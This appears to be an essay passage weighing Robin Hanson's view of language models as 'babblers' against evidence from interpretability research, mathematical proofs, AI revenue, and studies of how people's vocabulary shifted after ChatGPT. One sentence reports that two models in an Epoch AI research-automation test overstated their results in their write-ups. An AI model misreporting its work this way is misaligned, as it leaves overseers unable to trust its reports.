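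The best evidence on the other side comes from looking inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that stood for Texas, which then led to "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model used an intermediate step that appeared nowhere in the text, and did not simply link "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

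They also found that the model planned its rhymes. Before writing the second line of a couplet, it had already activated possible last words, and when they suppressed one of these, the model wrote a line ending in another. The model produces its words one after another, as in Hanson's account of writing, but it can choose a word well before writing it. The evidence is partial, since their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

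Current models also learn from more than text. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model therefore learns more than what people tend to write, because an answer that only sounds right isn't rewarded. It also learns to write out long chains of reasoning, where it can work out an intermediate result and use it later. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that such training raised one model's score on a hard American school mathematics contest from about 16% to over 70%. So the success of today's models doesn't show that text statistics alone would have been enough.

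The most impressive results have come from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Babbling could not have produced this proof, because mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years, so there was no existing proof to imitate, and a checker doesn't accept a step because it sounds right. Claude did not work alone, though. By his own account,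 which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

Progress has been more uneven where answers are harder to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which already had information about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task. This is only one task, but general AI would have to do such work as well as the people who do it now.

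Experts still disagree about what this amounts to. In a September 2026 post quoted in Tabarrok (2026), *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he never expects to be needed to prove a theorem again. In Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu grants that current models have impressive capabilities but argues that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence". He sees intelligence as general-purpose and usually well adapted to its environment. The two positions are compatible, since a machine can surpass mathematicians at proving theorems and still lack the general competence Acemoglu has in mind.

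### Hanson's own forecasts

Hanson argues for long AI timelines without mentioning babbling. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he argued that most innovation comes from many small improvements. He reasoned that if AI was only halfway to human level after seventy years of work, it was very unlikely to cover the rest in the next five. He also pointed out that every AI boom had produced impressive demonstrations, which people had taken as signs that human-level AI was near.

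Hanson had made that mistake himself. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a short piece for the magazine Return, he recalls leaving graduate school for Silicon Valley in 1983 because AI seemed close to matching people. The piece also contains his last known estimate for human-level AI. He put the median date at roughly 2150 and was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years. He guessed that emulations, computer copies of human brains, were slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first. The piece is undated, but it mentions GPT-3 and DALL-E as the systems in the news, so he probably wrote it before GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

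Hanson prefers to judge AI by what people pay for it. He wrote in the same piece that AI earned far less than human workers and that its share was rising very slowly. He also bet that the GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, according to *Will Robin Hanson win a bet*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. The 360 forecasters gave him a 0.1% chance of winning.

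OpenAI's annualized revenue was $1 billion in August 2023, $2 billion by February 2024 and $3.4 billion by June, according to the Manifold prediction-market page *Will OpenAI reach $12B annualized revenue by end of 2025?* If revenue never fell below each of these rates after reaching it, OpenAI took in at least $2.8 billion between August 2023 and the end of 2024. Nearly all of that came from GPT models, so Hanson was wrong by a wide margin.

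The lost bet doesn't refute his date of 2150, but it weakens one of his reasons for it. OpenAI took in $6 billion from August to December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?*. That is about $14 billion a year, or roughly 0.01% of the world economy, so OpenAI's share was still as small as Hanson would have expected. But its revenue had grown quickly, by a factor of about fourteen in a little over two years.

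## Is much human talk babble, and have people changed how they talk?

Hanson also claims in his post that simple word associations are enough for most polite conversation and for much of what public intellectuals say. Sarah Constantin discussed this claim in her 2019 essay on GPT-2, whose samples had seemed fine to her until she read them closely.

### What a quick reading misses

One sample imitated a press release about the discovery of unicorns. A scientist names the animals after their "distinctive horn", but in the next sentence they have four. In another, a battle from *The Lord of the Rings* ends as the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Constantin noticed more when the subject interested her. She read a sample about Spanish history closely and found it absurd, but she lost focus while reading one about video games, which seemed fine to her. A few of her acquaintances looked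 for flaws in the samples and found none.

She thought conversation worked much the same way. She had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but most could not solve a simple maths problem. She had also taught schoolteachers who were very bad at formal mathematical reasoning but witty and warm after hours. She concluded that making a good impression requires little of whatever ability maths tests measure.

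These are anecdotes, and OpenAI had picked the samples. They also support Hanson less than they seem to, because the applicants who could solve the problem sounded no brighter than those who couldn't. Even people who reason well may not show it in easy talk.

Hanson had no scores to back up his impression of students, but physics teachers have collected some. The Force Concept Inventory is a multiple-choice test about force and motion in everyday language. It asks, for example, whether a heavy truck or a small car exerts more force on the other when they collide. The forces are equal, but the truck is a tempting answer. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-Engagement Versus Traditional Methods*, gathered results on this test and a similar one from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students. He worked out how much of the possible improvement each class had made:

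g = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

In the 14 courses where teachers mainly lectured, g averaged 0.23. A class that began with 45% correct answers would have ended with about 58%, though most of these students presumably passed.

In the other 48 courses, students worked through the concepts in class and discussed them, and g averaged 0.48. That would take the same class to about 71%, so shallow learning depends partly on how people teach. The wrong answers also probably don't come from word associations. People push things around long before they study physics, and the idea that heavier things push harder is a mistaken concept. Hake's numbers support Hanson's remark that students miss conceptual questions, but give little support to his explanation of why.

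Hanson also wrote that ignorant audiences mistake babbling for depth. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) tested something close to this in *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*. In their first study, 280 students rated ten sentences that two websites assembled from random buzzwords, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The average rating was 2.6 on a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). Students who did better on reasoning tests gave lower ratings. So a sentence with no thought behind it can seem mildly deep, although some students may have assumed that somebody meant something by it. The study is about listeners, though, and a speaker who impresses such an audience may still understand the subject.

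### From machine output to human thought

GPT-2 also wrote a homework essay on the causes of the American Civil War, which Scott Alexander reprinted in his blog post *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019). One reader commented that it sounded so much like a high-school essay that the median high-school essay must be "total garbage". Another replied that the median essay is a bit more coherent than that.

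Even a perfect match would not show that students and GPT-2 produce text by the same process. A child may recite from memory that seven times eight is 56, while a calculator gets the same answer by multiplying.

Alexander thought that people and GPT-2 work alike. He described the brain as a prediction machine that completes "Luke, I am your" before we consciously think about it, and he thought people write essays by the same process. He compared GPT-2's stories to dreams, which also keep a rough plot while characters appear and vanish. But he thought GPT-2 had gained a rudimentary understanding of the Civil War by learning to predict text about it. If he is right, people who write by predicting words aren't necessarily babbling.

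In *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, Buck, Fabien and Lawrence tested how well people predict text. Sixty players each saw the beginning of a random web page, guessed the next token, saw the right answer and guessed again. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 49% of the time on the same kind of text. A model with only 125 million parameters, about as good as GPT-2's predecessor, beat every player except one who had made just 70 guesses. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

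In a second game, players saw two possible next tokens and judged how much more likely one was than the other. They did worse than a two-layer toy model. This result is less reliable, because players had only eleven ratios to choose from and some found the scoring confusing.

People write more coherently than GPT-2 did, yet they are worse than even smaller models at guessing the next token. Buck and colleagues explain that the two tasks are very different. Guessing well requires knowing everything that strangers might plausibly write next, including their habits of punctuation and phrasing, while a writer needs only one sensible way to go on. So people don't seem to write well by being good at guessing the next token, which counts against taking Hanson's description of writing as an account of what goes on in people's heads.

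The game can't settle the question. Players deliberately guessed words in other people's sentences, whereas a speaker already has some idea of what she wants to say. She may also predict words quickly and unconsciously, which typed guesses don't measure. And someone could be bad at the game and still rely on stock phrases at a party.

Polite talk can also be useful without being deep. Hanson grants that babbling can comfort people, and a condolence may be the right thing to say even if it makes no deep point. One of his examples is asking about the illness of somebody's mother. The question is easy to predict once the subject comes up, but a friend has to remember that the mother is ill, and the friend shows care by asking. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use words to perform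 social actions as well as to convey information.

There is good evidence that language models learn more than low-order correlations, so GPT-4.5 may have used deeper knowledge to imitate small talk in the Turing test. Its success therefore doesn't show that low-order correlations are enough for five minutes of small talk. ELIZA is a cleaner test because its rules are known to be shallow, and judges took it for the human much less often than GPT-4.5. Small talk thus seems to need much more than keyword rules, though perhaps less than an economics exam does.

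### Words people picked up and words they dropped

Hanson expected people to avoid any style that machines could produce. At first, many people instead picked up words that ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve".

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for these words in unscripted podcasts, where speakers can't paste in a machine's text. Their updated data cover 824,634 episodes up to April 2026. They compared each word with a combination of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour, chosen so that its use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. They then measured how far the two diverged afterwards. The table shows the results for "delve".

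| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

Words other than "delve" also became more common. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, and "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained so.

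Yakura's team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. This is a problem for Hanson's argument, because people can't avoid a machine's word choices unless they notice them.

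Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied podcasts whose speakers are closer to the public intellectuals Hanson had in mind, including *The Ezra Klein Show* and *Conversations with Tyler*. They compared 11 million words from before 2022 with 11 million from after it. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less so, but 13 of the 20 changes were small enough to be due to chance. Neither study directly tests Hanson's prediction that speech would become less simple and less predictable, because counting single words is a poor measure of either. A better test would measure how predictable whole sentences were in such conversations before and after ChatGPT.

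In writing, it is harder to tell whether people have changed how they write or a machine has written for them. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024. Words that models overuse became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured how much the complexity of writing varied from text to text in Reddit stories, local American news and computer science abstracts. The variation shrank in all three after ChatGPT's release, although the abstracts had already been growing more alike for years. When the team had language models polish older texts written by people, the variation fell by 21–50%. Someone who lets a model tidy up a draft may therefore lose some of their own style without meaning to.

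Yet writing has not become more uniform everywhere. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed all 14,262 papers from a leading conference on how people use computers. They found that vocabulary had become more varied since ChatGPT. The share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper rose slightly from 2021 but was back in its old range by 2026. The papers also became much harder to read, with the median reading-ease score falling from 32 in 2020 to 19 in 2026. That resembles Hanson's forecast of less "easy-to-understand" language, but the shift towards longer words began in 2021, before authors could have used ChatGPT.

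The best evidence that people avoid machine style is the later decline of "delve". In March and April 2024, researchers published lists of words that ChatGPT overuses. In *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), Geng and Trotta tracked such words in the abstracts of 1.3 million scientific papers. "Delve" and "intricate" began to decline that April, while "significant", which is too ordinary to arouse suspicion, kept rising. Other researchers had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May, but Geng and Trotta argue that a new model would have taken longer to affect papers.

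Changes in the models probably still explain part of the fall. According to Yakura and colleagues, later GPT versions use "delve" less than people do. But use of the word also fell below its old level in unscripted speech, and the same team found no general decline in the spoken use of words that ChatGPT avoids. So it seems unlikely that speakers were only copying the newer models. Embarrassment is a better explanation, though the size of the drop is uncertain and could be anywhere from 7% to 57% for the sample of all categories.

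People can be criticised for sounding like AI. Morgenstern and colleagues showed 74 students in Vermont a short conversation in which one person remarks "this feels very chatgpt". Some took this as a rebuke of the other person's attitude or behaviour rather than a guess about who wrote the words. Drucker (2026) reports in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* that in May 2026 social media users accused Nike of using AI because of a dash in a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner. Crick (2026) set out to defend the em dash in *Who will speak for the em dash?* and found that such defences were already a genre.

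Em dashes have become more common anyway. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied web pages published since ChatGPT's release and counted 5.8 em dashes per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 11.2 in early 2026. The count mixes human and machine text, since more than a third of such pages showed signs of AI authorship by July 2026. Medical researchers also use em dashes more. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found that the share of clinical preprints with em dashes in their discussion sections had roughly tripled, to almost one in five in 2025.

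Meanwhile, the models have changed. In *AI Tells*, a study for a marketing agency, Druck (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. Anyone who gives up the dash to avoid sounding like a machine is avoiding a habit this model has largely lost. Astra has other habits, though, and is 12 times as likely as human writers to mention what something isn't.

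That habit has already reached academic papers. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) reports that "rather than" appeared seven times as often in 2026 papers on language technology as in 2019 ones. Two experienced reviewers, who didn't know which year each example came from, found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying and almost none of the 2019 ones. People may come to avoid this phrase too, but so far irritation has not stopped it from spreading.

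### Deep sense, distinctive style and insider talk

Dropping a suspicious word is a much smaller change than the ones Hanson imagined. He hoped people would talk in ways that make deep sense to experts, and nobody seems to have measured whether they now do so more often. The conference papers became denser, but their longer words don't show that the concepts are deeper. Models can also now solve many graduate economics problems that they have never seen. Hanson expected people to talk sense because it would set them apart from machines, but in fields like economics it no longer does.

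There is slightly more evidence about distinctive personal styles. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited a model's drafts to match their own way of writing. The edited texts contained five times as many contractions as the drafts, so people do restore some of their own style. But they removed only 23% of the 254 em dashes. They were also editing because a researcher had asked them to sound like themselves, and they may do less with an ordinary email.

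A distinctive style may not protect anyone from imitation for long. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), a trained writer and a specially trained model each imitated the novelist Junot Díaz. All three expert readers who judged the pair thought the model had captured his style better. One praised the model's sentence fragments and Spanish slang, and found the human version too restrained. Someone with an unusual way of talking and few recordings would be harder to copy than a well-known novelist, whose published books supply plenty of examples.

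Hanson thought machines might lack the data to follow insider talk, but no study appears to have measured whether people use more of it now. The nearest evidence is that groups disagree about what machine-written text sounds like. Besides the students, Morgenstern and colleagues studied 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors had flagged text as AI-generated. The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while the editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotion. A student who adds some warmth to sound human could therefore sound like a chatbot to Wikipedia editors.

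Models can imitate at least a broad version of insider style. In the Turing test, GPT-4.5 was far more convincing when it played a young person steeped in slang and internet culture. But the judges were strangers, so the test didn't cover private jokes or references that only a few friends would understand. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examines the related question of whether models can reproduce how a writer's style changes from year to year. It follows individual authors, though, and a group's slang can change within weeks. Hanson's point about scarce data may also matter less than he expected, because a model that can read a group's recent messages doesn't need to have learned its slang in training.
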